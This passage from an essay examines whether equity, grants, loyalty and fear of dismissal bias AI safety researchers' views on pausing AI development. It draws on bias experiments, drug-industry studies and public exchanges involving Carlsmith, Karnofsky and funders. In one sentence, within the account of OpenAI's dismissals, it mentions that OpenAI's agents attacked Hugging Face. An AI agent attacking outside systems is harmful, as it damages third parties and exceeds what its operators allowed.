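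Engel and Glöckner then raised the prize to €100, paid to one winner in ten, and ran the experiment again with 92 new students. The students took almost twice as long to answer, but the gap between the two sides was 16 percentage points, slightly larger than before.

The students had also rated the pieces of evidence before and after, on a scale from −500 to 500. In the first experiment, those on the prosecution side lowered their ratings of the evidence for innocence by 125 points on average, but raised their ratings of the evidence for guilt by only 10. Those on the defence side likewise lowered their ratings of the evidence for guilt. The students hadn't avoided the opposing evidence, since differences in what they chose to look up didn't explain the gap. So a biased expert may know the opposing arguments thoroughly and still underrate them. Having read everything the other side has written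 is therefore a weaker answer to a charge of bias, for researchers on either side of the pause debate.

These results are weaker than they may look. Engel and Glöckner used one-sided statistical tests, which look for an effect only in the direction they predicted. With two-sided tests, neither gap in predicted verdicts would have been significant by the usual standard. The bias was also undetectable among the half of the students who took longest to answer, perhaps because reflection corrected it or because less biased people reflect more. This is weak evidence that years of reflection would correct bias in AI researchers, because students in the first experiment took about 24 seconds on average to answer, and a few more seconds of thought after leaving a role is hardly comparable to years of thought inside one.

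Even if the effect is taken at face value, there was plenty of disagreement within each side. Half of the defence interns still expected a conviction, so a person's role would have been a poor guide to her answer.

The students also had no shares, and bias could only cost them money, so arguing for a side was apparently enough to bias them. This matters for salaried employees who own no equity, and at least as much for campaigners, whose job is to argue for one side. Loyalty may have a similar effect. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a bad-tempered football match between their universities. Each university's students counted fewer fouls by their own team than the other university's students did.

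AI safety researchers who give an opinion on pausing are judging a rule that would bind their own field. A study publicised by Carnegie Mellon University examined a similar situation. Loewenstein had heard doctors object to a hospital's new conflict-of-interest policy, and wondered whether their objections would sound as ridiculous if the policy seemed to concern another profession. Loewenstein's team tested physicians and then financial planners, and found motivated bias in how both groups judged such policies.

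### Drug trials and passive smoking

Outside the laboratory, by far the most evidence comes from medicine. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, written for Cochrane, which reviews medical research, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by sponsor. They report that studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked. If 50 in every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would.

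Bias may not explain all of that difference. A company has good reason to pay for a large trial only when earlier work makes success likely, and its trials would then succeed more often even if everyone involved were impartial. But Lundh and colleagues also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than in other studies (risk ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98), though only six papers had measured this. Choosing better drugs would not explain this mismatch, since a better drug should improve the results as much as the conclusions.

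The flaws in method that medical reviewers' standard checklists detect did not explain the sponsors' advantage either, so a reader who looked only for badly conducted trials would have missed it.

Sponsorship ties a company to a study, whereas equity ties a safety researcher to the company personally. Personal ties seem to matter too. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites an analysis of randomised trials in which lead investigators with financial ties to a company were more likely to report positive results.

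Reviews of research on passive smoking are a closer comparison with opinions about a pause. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Review articles interpret published research, so authors with and without industry ties had access to the same studies. Those with ties to tobacco companies were much more likely to conclude that passive smoking was harmless. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers with money from the soda industry were also much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity.

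### How accurate studies can mislead

Researchers can produce this pattern without writing anything false. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the points at which, according to the Cochrane reviewers, a sponsor can influence a study: framing the question, designing and running the study, analysing the data, choosing which results to report and describing them in the conclusion. A company might compare its new drug with a dummy pill instead of the best existing treatment. Every number in the report could be correct, but the comparison wouldn't help a doctor choose between the new drug and the existing treatment.

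Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from social media research in which benefits and harms were held to different statistical thresholds. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. In one study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted anything below 0.1. When Meta and a group of academics looked for harmful effects on the 2020 US election, they applied a stricter correction, under which a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform did not count as significant, although its uncorrected p-value was 0.015.

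The correction is good practice in a study that tests many outcomes, so the difference between the two papers may not have been deliberate. But the difference still made benefits easier to establish than harms.

Companies can also choose which questions get attention. Coca-Cola paid for research on how inactivity causes obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on how asbestos causes lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, but the research helped tobacco companies by giving people something else to blame. An AI company could similarly fund many sound papers on how to deploy models safely and none on how inspectors might verify a halt. Someone who read the whole literature would then learn very little about how to stop AI development.

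Finally, a company can find scientists whose methods or opinions already suit it, fund them, and otherwise leave them alone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". Makers of drugs for irregular heartbeats funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective, and many of those scientists became prominent in their field as a result.

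Selection differs from influence, in which money changes somebody's mind. Suppose 50 of 100 researchers think a pause could work and 50 think it couldn't, and an AI company hires 20 from the second group. Everyone hired would think a pause couldn't work, and of the 80 researchers outside the company, 50 would think it could, though nobody had changed their mind. The bargaining and courtroom experiments measured influence alone, because participants were assigned to sides at random. The figures on drugs and tobacco combine influence and selection, and nobody can tell from them how much of each there was.

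### Technology and AI research

Research on technology companies is thinner. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue from cases, most about social media, and don't estimate how much industry money changes results. Their main worry is that technology companies control the data outsiders would need to check them. Company scientists generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish. In the 2020 election project, the outside scientists needed Meta's approval for their experimental designs, and the independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Readers of its academic partners' work learned only later that Meta had taken 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period.

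The problem is at least as serious for frontier AI. The people who know most about an unreleased model's abilities usually work for the company that built it, so the best-informed opinions on a pause tend to come from people with a stake in the outcome.

Disclosure in the field is patchy too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than a thousand people on Meta's research blog who had received funding or fellowships from the company, but only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. The comparison is rough, because one recipient may publish ten papers and another none. They also found authors who declared a company's funding and then stated they had no competing interests.

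Bosten and Kleinberg measured industry ties in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language and produced today's chatbots. They classified authors' affiliations in 58,687 papers from the field's main conferences, workshops and journals, and found that 27.65% had at least one author who worked for a company. The proportion stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than a third in 2024. Prestigious conferences had a higher proportion than workshops, which had 18%. EMNLP, one of the largest conferences, had 35%. Only 2.68% of all the papers came entirely from company authors, so most of the ties were collaborations with academics.

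These figures show how common one kind of tie is, and Bosten and Kleinberg are careful not to call the papers biased. They treat any company affiliation as a conflict of interest, even for someone writing about Finnish grammar whose employer has no stake in the answer. Their method also misses a professor who owns shares in an AI company or receives a grant from one, because the paper lists only her university. They suggest comparing the same researchers' work before and after they join a company. This would help separate influence from selection, although people may also join a company because their views have started to change.

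### From drug trials to forecasts about a pause

Lundh and colleagues could count how often sponsored and independent studies favoured a product because drug trials have measurable outcomes. An opinion on pausing AI is mostly a forecast about politics and technology, and nobody can test it by running hundreds of pauses and comparing the results. Applying the 1.27 ratio from medicine to researchers' views on a pause would therefore be a mistake.

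On Kunda's account, such open questions should leave more room for bias than a drug trial does. Expertise may not help much. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that negotiators' judgements became more self-serving when they had more background information. However, open questions also leave more room for honest disagreement. Interests could therefore bias opinions about a pause more than they bias drug trials, yet explain a smaller share of the differences between people.

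The gap between two camps is also weak evidence of which one is wrong. In the lawsuit, each side's prediction could be compared with the judge's figure of $30,560, but there is no such figure for a pause. Because people chose their own camps, the gap also includes any differences in the beliefs and values that led them there.

The laboratory stakes were tiny. In the 1995 experiment, the entire $100,000 claim was worth $10 in real money, and the students held their roles for less than an afternoon. A founder with billions in shares and years of public commitment might be much more biased, or might take much more care, and the experiments don't show which. One result points towards more bias. Asking people to consider the weaknesses in their case had worked well on MBA students, but it failed when other researchers tried it with practising lawyers on their actual cases. Those researchers suggested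 that people who are more invested in the outcome may resist correction.

The evidence is less complete for pause advocates. The drug and tobacco studies concern commercial money, and a campaign group funded by worried donors differs from a tobacco company in many ways. The experiments on assigned roles apply to both camps, since they show people drifting towards whichever side they had to argue. They give similar reason to suspect a campaigner and a company spokesperson, but they don't show that the two are equally biased.

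An opinion on pausing also includes a judgement of what is fair, for example to people who are ill now. Stark and Milyavsky found bias in this kind of judgement harder to correct. When their law students listed the weaknesses in their own client's case, their predictions of the judge's award became less biased, but their views of a fair settlement stayed as self-serving as before.

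## The charge against safety researchers employed by AI companies

Critics usually make the charge against company researchers in a sentence or two. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. Safety researchers at frontier AI companies have a large stake in continued development.
2. A large stake tends to bias people's judgement when the evidence is ambiguous.
3. The evidence on whether to pause is ambiguous.
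4. These researchers oppose a pause.
5. Their opposition is therefore partly a product of the stake.

A biased person can still be right, so the conclusion doesn't imply that a pause would be wise. It also doesn't show which researchers' views the stake has changed. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 safety researchers would oppose a pause if they had nothing to gain or lose, and 70 actually oppose it. The conclusion is then true of the group, but 60 of the 70 opponents would have held the same view anyway, and an outsider couldn't tell which ones.

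### Accusations of bias and of dishonesty

Some critics only point out that the researchers have a conflict of interest. In 2024 someone on an online forum defended Anthropic as a company still working out its views, with more information and talent than most. Someone replied that it would be remiss not to mention the "large conflict of interest" its analysts had. Other critics claim that the conflict has already biased the researchers' judgment. One commenter argued that almost anyone would give in to the prospect of winning billions, since doing so takes only "a bit of rationalization and self-deception".

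Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run AI Safety Camp, a training programme for newcomers to the field, criticises Anthropic as an institution. Ellen wrote that its focus had moved from cautious internal research "toward commercialising models for Amazon and the military", while career advisers kept recommending the company to talented engineers. A company's focus can shift this way without anyone lying or even changing their mind, for example if it hires more commercially minded people each year.

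A co-founder of Mechanize, the automation company, complained that a prominent figure in the effective altruism movement had called him a "sellout and traitor" on X for starting an AI company. A reply identified the tweet as coming from Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US. The co-founder wasn't a safety researcher at a frontier company, but people could say the same of someone who was. This is a much more serious accusation than bias, because it implies that the person knows he is betraying his side.

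A critic who alleges dishonesty has to show that a researcher doesn't believe what she says, but a critic who alleges bias doesn't. Drake Thomas, who in 2024 was working at Anthropic on pretraining (the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text), makes a similar distinction. Thomas thinks it "extremely implausible" that Anthropic's leaders are working together to deceive the staff while pursuing profit, partly because so many of the staff had left OpenAI in protest at that sort of behaviour. Thomas worries more that well-meaning leaders have biased beliefs about what would serve the company's mission, or report things selectively in ways that "don't feel internally like deception".

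### Objections to the argument

The claim that researchers have a large stake in continued development confuses how much they own with how much they would lose by speaking. Barnett's point about rich people who favour higher taxes applies here, since an ordinary researcher's opinion barely changes the chance of a pause and so puts little of their wealth at risk. Others deny that the stake gives researchers a reason to favour development. In a discussion begun by Samin, another critic of Anthropic, one commenter asked why the company's leaders would want an extra dollar if misaligned AI was going to kill them along with everyone else. Fear for one's own life is a real interest, but an ordinary researcher's opinion barely changes their chance of survival either.

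Critics have more trouble showing that researchers have a financial interest in opposing a pause, because a short binding pause might not hurt the leading company's shares. Their claim about financial stakes is therefore most convincing for a pause that lasts decades or that one company undertakes alone.

Good experimental evidence shows that having a stake in a question biases people's judgement, but employees choose their side, unlike the students in the experiments. If they opposed a pause before the company hired them, the job can't have caused their opposition. This selection explains why new recruits agree with the company, but they may still be slower than outsiders to change their minds when new evidence comes in.

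Ambiguity leaves room for honest disagreement as well as bias, so it helps the critics less than they tend to assume. Critics would have to show that company researchers oppose a pause more than otherwise similar people elsewhere. Even then, the difference could arise because people who already oppose a pause are more likely to join AI companies.

Many of these researchers don't oppose a pause, at least if every company would have to stop. The charge assumes that they do, and this assumption, which critics seldom state, is its weakest step. Besides the employees' petition for an international slowdown, several people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours both voluntary steps to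 slow down and binding rules that might slow every company, according to Fortune (2026).

Critics can still make a narrower charge against researchers who oppose their own company stopping alone. A lone stop would cost shareholders the most, so researchers who own shares have a clear financial reason to oppose it. But it is also the proposal with the strongest objection unrelated to their finances, which is that rivals would carry on. If a researcher says that everyone should stop but that her company shouldn't go first, she could be reasoning well or protecting her shares, and we can't tell which from her position alone.

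### The exchange over Joe Carlsmith's equity

The fullest public argument about this charge took place in November 2025, when Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, was leaving Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. Carlsmith (2025) explained his reasons at length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He put the probability that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future in the double digits. He thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to try. He also raised the issue of money, writing that he intended to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his equity lose value, but recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives".

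Adam Scholl asked one safety researcher why he felt comfortable taking equity in his employer at all. In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), Scholl had complained that nearly everyone whose job was to sound the alarm at AI companies would risk losing huge sums by doing so. Making sure that someone evaluating Claude's character would not lose a fortune if the evaluation suggested further training was unsafe seemed to him a basic precaution. He would also have liked such people to sell their shares in other AI companies, but thought this less urgent because staff have much more influence over the value of their own company.

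Thomas answered before Carlsmith did, and defended holding equity. Thomas had made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. Thomas couldn't remember ever thinking about the shares when arguing inside Anthropic for something that would cost the company money, and added that someone really influenced by equity would put more effort into reducing their taxes. Thomas thought social and professional surroundings were a far larger source of bias, and that even the choice between living in Berkeley and San Francisco had at least ten times as much effect as equity on how a person approached these questions.

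Another of Thomas's arguments is cleverer, but it helps the critics. Thomas estimated that 99% of the altruistic incentive to want Anthropic to do well came from colleagues' far larger pledges to similar causes, and so did not depend on owning shares. If so, giving up the shares would do little to make Thomas impartial. But the incentive would also apply to an employee paid entirely in cash, and perhaps to people outside the company who care about the same charities.

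A commenter objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences their decisions, so not having thought about money is poor evidence that money has no effect. Thomas agreed that the risk was real and that outsiders could reasonably find it plausible. "I'm not saying I'm unbiased!" Thomas wrote, citing a stable high-status job, the fear of hurting people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know. Thomas remained sure that the equity accounted for only a tiny fraction of the bias.

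The commenter was right about introspection, which is weak evidence for the same reason sincerity is. The remark about taxes is slightly better evidence because it concerns behaviour, but someone can be careless with tax forms and still find it comfortable to believe her employer is doing good.

Someone else wondered whether a man was right for the job if equity could sway his judgement. The reply was that people can barely measure the risk from AI, so it will seldom be obvious that a particular decision endangers humanity. Even honourable people are prone to rationalise in those conditions, which is why societies prefer not to give powerful positions to people with extreme conflicts of interest. That seems a better account of the problem than greed, and it doesn't require anyone to have a bad character.

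Another participant accepted that friends and colleagues might distort a person's views more than equity does, but concluded, contrary to Thomas, that an employee should refuse the equity and also have an explicit plan for resisting colleagues' influence. The participant thought this applied to AI pessimists too, but held people to a higher standard if their company's product might destroy the world.

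Carlsmith eventually replied that the conflict was real and that refusing equity would remove much of it. He said that owning shares might bias his beliefs. He added that even if his beliefs were accurate, he could still choose badly, because what was best for a shareholder might not be best for the world. Most discussions of the charge, including the five-step argument, cover only the risk of biased beliefs.

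He took the equity anyway, for the time being. He said he wanted the money to donate, and also for security, freedom in his later career, helping his family and perhaps raising children. He would keep thinking about the decision and might give up the shares if his role or the situation changed. He also discussed paying safety staff in cash but didn't settle on a policy.

Carlsmith's case doesn't fit the charge neatly. He accepted a financial conflict while supporting "the right kind" of global prohibition on superintelligence, which could cost him most of the value of his shares. But he didn't think Anthropic should shut down alone, and he hadn't signed the public statement calling for a prohibition. He said he was unsure whether lifting a ban should depend on strong public support, and that he might still sign. A critic could say this reservation served his interests, though philosophers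 are often reluctant to sign statements whose wording they doubt, and he had published many of his main views on AI risk before Anthropic hired him.

### Loyalty to the mission

A year later, a letter by a former colleague supported Thomas's suggestion that surroundings matter more than shares. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a team building research infrastructure. He left in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes a kind of bias that could affect an employee with no shares.

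Zarkesh's argument begins with the belief, which he considers sincere, that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. If that is true, keeping Anthropic ahead is altruistic, and compromising on safety to keep up becomes easier to justify. Zarkesh thinks this helps explain how the company's strategy changed. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much it seemed to take before the company would make a decision that risked falling behind.

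The belief also gives employees a reason to think badly of other companies. Anthropic justifies its work at the frontier largely by saying it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. That justification weakens as its staff see OpenAI more charitably. Zarkesh found this painful, because people whose identity rests on altruism don't want to discover that their work may have done harm. He writes, "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left."

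If he is right, the convenient belief that rivals are reckless supports two objections to pausing. An employee who holds it will conclude that her company mustn't stop alone, since reckless rivals would take the lead. She'll also doubt that a coordinated pause could work, since they would cheat. Zarkesh gives an example of how a rival's actions can be interpreted in different ways. OpenAI recently published figures on how well its underlying models predict text, which companies usually guard closely. He sees this as an olive branch, but grants that OpenAI may favour a system of pacing based on those figures because it would suit OpenAI. An employee who already distrusts OpenAI can easily accept the self-interested explanation and look no further.

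Paying staff in cash or giving their shares to charity would not reduce the bias that comes from wanting to feel proud of one's job. This bias is also harder than greed to separate from good reasons. An employee's view of OpenAI may come from that wish or from evidence about whether OpenAI would keep an agreement, and only the evidence is relevant to whether a pause would work.

Zarkesh's letter is the testimony of one person, who built models and infrastructure and did not work on a safety team. People who leave a company also have a reason to think they were biased when they worked there, because thinking so makes leaving look wise. He has since had hundreds of conversations with staff at other companies, people in AI safety, and journalists, who may have influenced him as his old colleagues once did. He credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying its next model and moving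 many researchers to safety work, which a company wholly unable to accept falling behind would not have made.

IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter, adds that Zarkesh used to call Anthropic's culture a hive mind when he worked there, but did not realise that its distrust might be turning potential partners into enemies. He also told his former colleagues that he understood the history behind their distrust of OpenAI.

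### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. The researchers published a letter a week later, and OpenAI defended its decision the next day.

The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies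 on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published. OpenAI gave few specifics, and the researchers have an obvious interest in having their own account believed. Neither side says the three lost their jobs for their opinions on pausing, so the case is only indirect evidence about what happens to staff who call for a pause.

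The dismissals may still affect what the researchers' former colleagues say. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the researchers wrote that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. A researcher who doesn't know exactly which conversations with METR broke the rules has a reason to avoid talking to METR at all, and perhaps to avoid drawing attention to herself in other ways.

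Fear of this kind can distort what the public hears without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 safety researchers think it should stop training new models and 60 think it should continue. If all 60 speak freely but only ten of the 40 do, the public hears from 70 researchers, and just 14% of them want to stop. Newer employees may hear much the same selection of views at work and conclude that hardly anyone sensible wants to stop, which could begin to change their own beliefs.

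How much of this happens is unclear. Company staff have signed petitions, and a few, such as Jacob Coxon, have resigned in public. Carlsmith negotiated terms before he joined Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to write publicly about his work there, but can otherwise write freely about AI if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He acknowledged that informal pressures might still restrict him, and said he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. A well-known writer with other job offers can probably get better terms than a junior researcher, whose silence would also attract less notice.

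### Reasons that do not depend on pay

Several of the reasons company staff give for opposing a pause would be equally strong or weak if the staff were unpaid. The most common is that rivals would carry on. In remarks to *TIME* quoted by Frontier Voices, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Carlsmith considered the reply that each company should act as it wants all of them to act, but rejected it because some developers say they would proceed whatever anyone else did.

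People can check part of this by reading what rival companies and governments have promised, and by watching whether anyone slows down in response to Anthropic's six-week delay. Neither check is very informative, since promises are easy to make and rivals may hardly notice six weeks. The pause Irving defends, in which a company halts and resumes if nobody follows, would be a much better test. Staff who reject even that need a further reason, such as that the company would fall too far behind while it waited.

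A second common reason is that some useful work can only be done at the frontier. Carlsmith's examples include studying the newest models for dangerous behaviour, sharing the evidence with governments, and setting standards that other companies might copy. Outsiders can check how much of this Anthropic does, whether its rivals have adopted its practices, and which laws it has lobbied for. One commenter on Carlsmith's post saw little sign of support for restraint in Anthropic's lobbying, despite thinking many employees, like Carlsmith, supported it.

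Nobody can check what would have happened without Anthropic. Carlsmith thought the world would be worse off without it, though he was less sure than he wanted to be, and he noted that the answer depends on what its staff would have done instead. He was also wary of any argument for the company that relied on it doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

Carlsmith also argues that a pause is mostly a way to gain time for safety research, so somebody has to do the research. This is a good reason to employ safety researchers during a pause, but a weaker reason to keep training more capable models. The case for further training would be stronger if safety methods developed on today's models regularly failed on the next generation, because researchers would then need the new models to learn anything useful. Researchers can test whether the methods fail by repeating old experiments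 on each new model, and outside researchers could do some of this work if companies gave them access.

An interviewer asked Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, how capable a model would have to be before he would halt. Speaking for himself, he said that capability wasn't the deciding factor. He would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If nobody could tell whether it wanted to, his decision would depend on what stopping would achieve. Announcing a halt might shock governments into acting, or people might laugh at the company and continue the race.

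Evaluators can look for signs of harmful intent in a model, although the company decides how much of their evidence the public sees. Predicting the political effect of stopping is much harder, and Karnofsky called it "an inherently difficult political judgement". To make that judgement, he would ask his policy team and people with contacts at other AI companies, many of whom would have a stake in the answer.

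## Researchers and groups funded by people with stakes in AI companies

Karnofsky had a financial interest in Anthropic for years before he worked there, because he is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Some other people who write about pausing AI don't work for an AI company but have a stake in one through a grant, a marriage or a career plan. Readers who distrust company researchers and turn to outsiders may therefore find the same conflicts of interest in a less direct form.

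### How a stake reaches an outsider

This funding most often comes as grants. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, estimated in early 2025 that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Many organisations got about 80% of their budgets from it. Such organisations depend on their funder about as much as employees depend on an employer. Good Ventures gives mainly through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

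A grant creates a conflict of interest over pausing AI only if the funder cares what the grantee says about a pause, or if a pause would shrink the funder's wealth. Suppose a researcher named Tom runs a group that gets 80% of its budget from a donor with 60% of her fortune in AI shares. A pause that cut the value of those shares by 40% would shrink her fortune by 24%. If she reduced all her grants in proportion, Tom would lose about 19% of his budget. If she dropped him because she disliked his views, he would lose 80%, so like Ruth at her company, he has more to fear from displeasing his donor than from a fall in share prices.

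Companies sometimes pay for outside research more directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists as backers of a research fund of more than $10 million.

Marriage usually creates a stronger financial dependence than a grant does, because couples tend to share their money. If Daniela Amodei's holding is close to the founders' average, she and her husband, Karnofsky, own about $20 billion in Anthropic stock, most of it pledged to charity. Friendships are harder to value in dollars, but one critic of Open Philanthropy, worried about how many friends its leaders had at Anthropic, cited Caplan's view that friendship is often a bigger conflict of interest than money.

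The hope of a later job is the hardest of these ties to observe, because it doesn't appear in shareholding or grant records and a researcher may not have admitted it to herself. Carlsmith and Karnofsky both went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Neither move shows that the prospect of a job affected earlier work, but anyone who would like to follow them has a reason to avoid antagonizing the company. That reason is stronger for a junior researcher in a field with few large employers than for someone with plenty of other offers.

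### Karnofsky's disclosure and what he did next

In 2023, while still at Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky opened a post about pausing by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI "via my spouse". He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers built it soon and on roughly the current path. "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," he wrote. He meant a global halt, backed by regulation, to work on more capable models and on the chips and algorithms behind them. The halt might last decades, with small steps forward whenever researchers could show that the risk was negligible.

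He endorsed such a halt even though it would probably have destroyed most of the value of his wife's shares. But the endorsement committed him to little, because he was describing a world in which everybody shared his views. He was much less sure what to do in the real world. He thought a US law against training runs larger than those of the day would probably be good, even without international enforcement, but that an executive order the next president might cancel would be bad, because development could then resume faster than before.

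He confidently recommended a compromise, the responsible scaling policy, in which a company states which safety measures it must have in place before it builds models with particular dangerous abilities. Such policies suited the companies better than an immediate halt, but many people who owned no shares in them also supported the idea.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company told Fortune (2025) that he was working on its responsible scaling policy and reported to Kaplan, its chief scientist. A year later he led the writing of a new version. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he took "significant responsibility" for removing what many readers had understood as a promise to pause unilaterally if safety measures fell behind. He argued that the old policy might have required Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed thieves within two years, and that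 it could do that in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by something with a similar effect. He thought this might be worthwhile if other developers did the same, but didn't find it plausible that they would. He left open the possibility that Anthropic should one day stop unilaterally to sound the alarm.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic gave another reason for replacing its old policy. Reaching a threshold would trigger expensive measures or even a pause, so the policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. This amounts to an admission that Anthropic's stake could distort its own risk assessments.

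One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called Karnofsky's statements consistent over time, and another disagreed, citing the 2023 post. His two positions are compatible, since he had favoured a pause by everyone and was now rejecting a commitment to a pause by one company. But he did change his view of how tightly a company should bind itself. His marriage came before both statements, so it can't explain the change by itself. His job might, because he says he had been pushing for the new approach for about a year, roughly as long as he had worked at the company. But his own explanation, that he had seen from the inside how the old policy worked, fits the same dates.

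### Investing in AI to pay for safety

Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in Anthropic's first funding round and are two of the largest funders of AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient gave $409 million to the field in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money, gave $35 million.

In a 2025 online discussion of an essay critical of Anthropic, Tallinn said his policy was roughly to "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He argued that Anthropic would have raised the money elsewhere, because well-known AI founders had no trouble finding investors. He also said that he gives away more when he is richer, and that the world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares should do best. He admitted that the plan works badly if AI arrives very soon,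 because he can't easily sell shares in private companies.

The essay's author objected that an investment looks like an endorsement and makes it socially harder to criticise the company later. Tallinn agreed, and had discussed this worry at the time with Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent advocate of stopping AI development. He still didn't think the world would obviously be better if he had refused. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, gave similar reasons for turning down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai didn't want to signal approval of the company or become biased in its favour "in my thoughts and speech".

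Tallinn's point about founders is a good answer to the charge that he sped up AI, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. If other investors would have replaced him, the company would be much the same without his investment, but he wouldn't own the shares. Still, his stake doesn't seem to have made him oppose restrictions. His published grant priorities include speed limits on AI, committees that can veto it, and off-switches. The essay's author thought that several of these were too complicated to enforce and might even help the companies, which could accept them and undermine them later.

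### What grantees think they can say

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the LessWrong forum. He has claimed that Open Philanthropy's grantees learned what to avoid saying without anybody telling them. People who caused embarrassment got less and less money, he wrote, unless they changed their behaviour. He thought it had become safe to criticise OpenAI once Open Philanthropy's relationship with it had broken down, but that criticising Anthropic was slightly risky. In his view, it was fine to mix praise and criticism of Anthropic, but not to tell the company that it was harmful or should stop.

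Habryka described his account as speculative, and he had an interest in the matter, since Lightcone was among the organisations he said could no longer get funding. Most of his complaint had nothing to do with AI shares. He thought the funder avoided anything right of centre in policy work because of Moskovitz's ties to the Democratic Party, and he said he didn't attribute this to conflicts of interest. Todd's list of what Good Ventures had stopped funding includes many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether digital minds can be sentient, and organisations such as LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Cutting off MIRI might suit an AI company, but the other cuts look more like attempts to avoid controversy.

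Another participant in that discussion said Open Philanthropy steered talented people towards testing models and writing scaling policies because it trusted the AI companies too much, and that it held back people who wanted to warn politicians bluntly. The participant expected Open Philanthropy to reply that those people were too inexperienced and might do damage, and allowed that its staff might simply be more hopeful about making AI safe.

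Coefficient has conceded that it holds too large a share of the field's funding, and has asked other donors to help "correct our blind spots". In October 2026 it said that it and Good Ventures would by default donate all their shares in the AI companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies affected by the policy work it funds. This is a serious answer to conflicts from a funder's investments, but it doesn't address friendships or the holdings of other people who give through Coefficient.

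Moskovitz's money now also reaches some of the people who complained. He is providing $29.0 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, almost as much as Tallinn. He has also put money into Lightcone Commons, a grant scheme that Habryka announced in July and whose evaluators include Soares and Yudkowsky. A funder who wanted to cut off critics of AI companies would be unlikely to let them help decide where his money goes. Habryka may still have been right about earlier years, though, and organisations that still believe his account may remain careful about what they say.

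### Why pause groups get so little money

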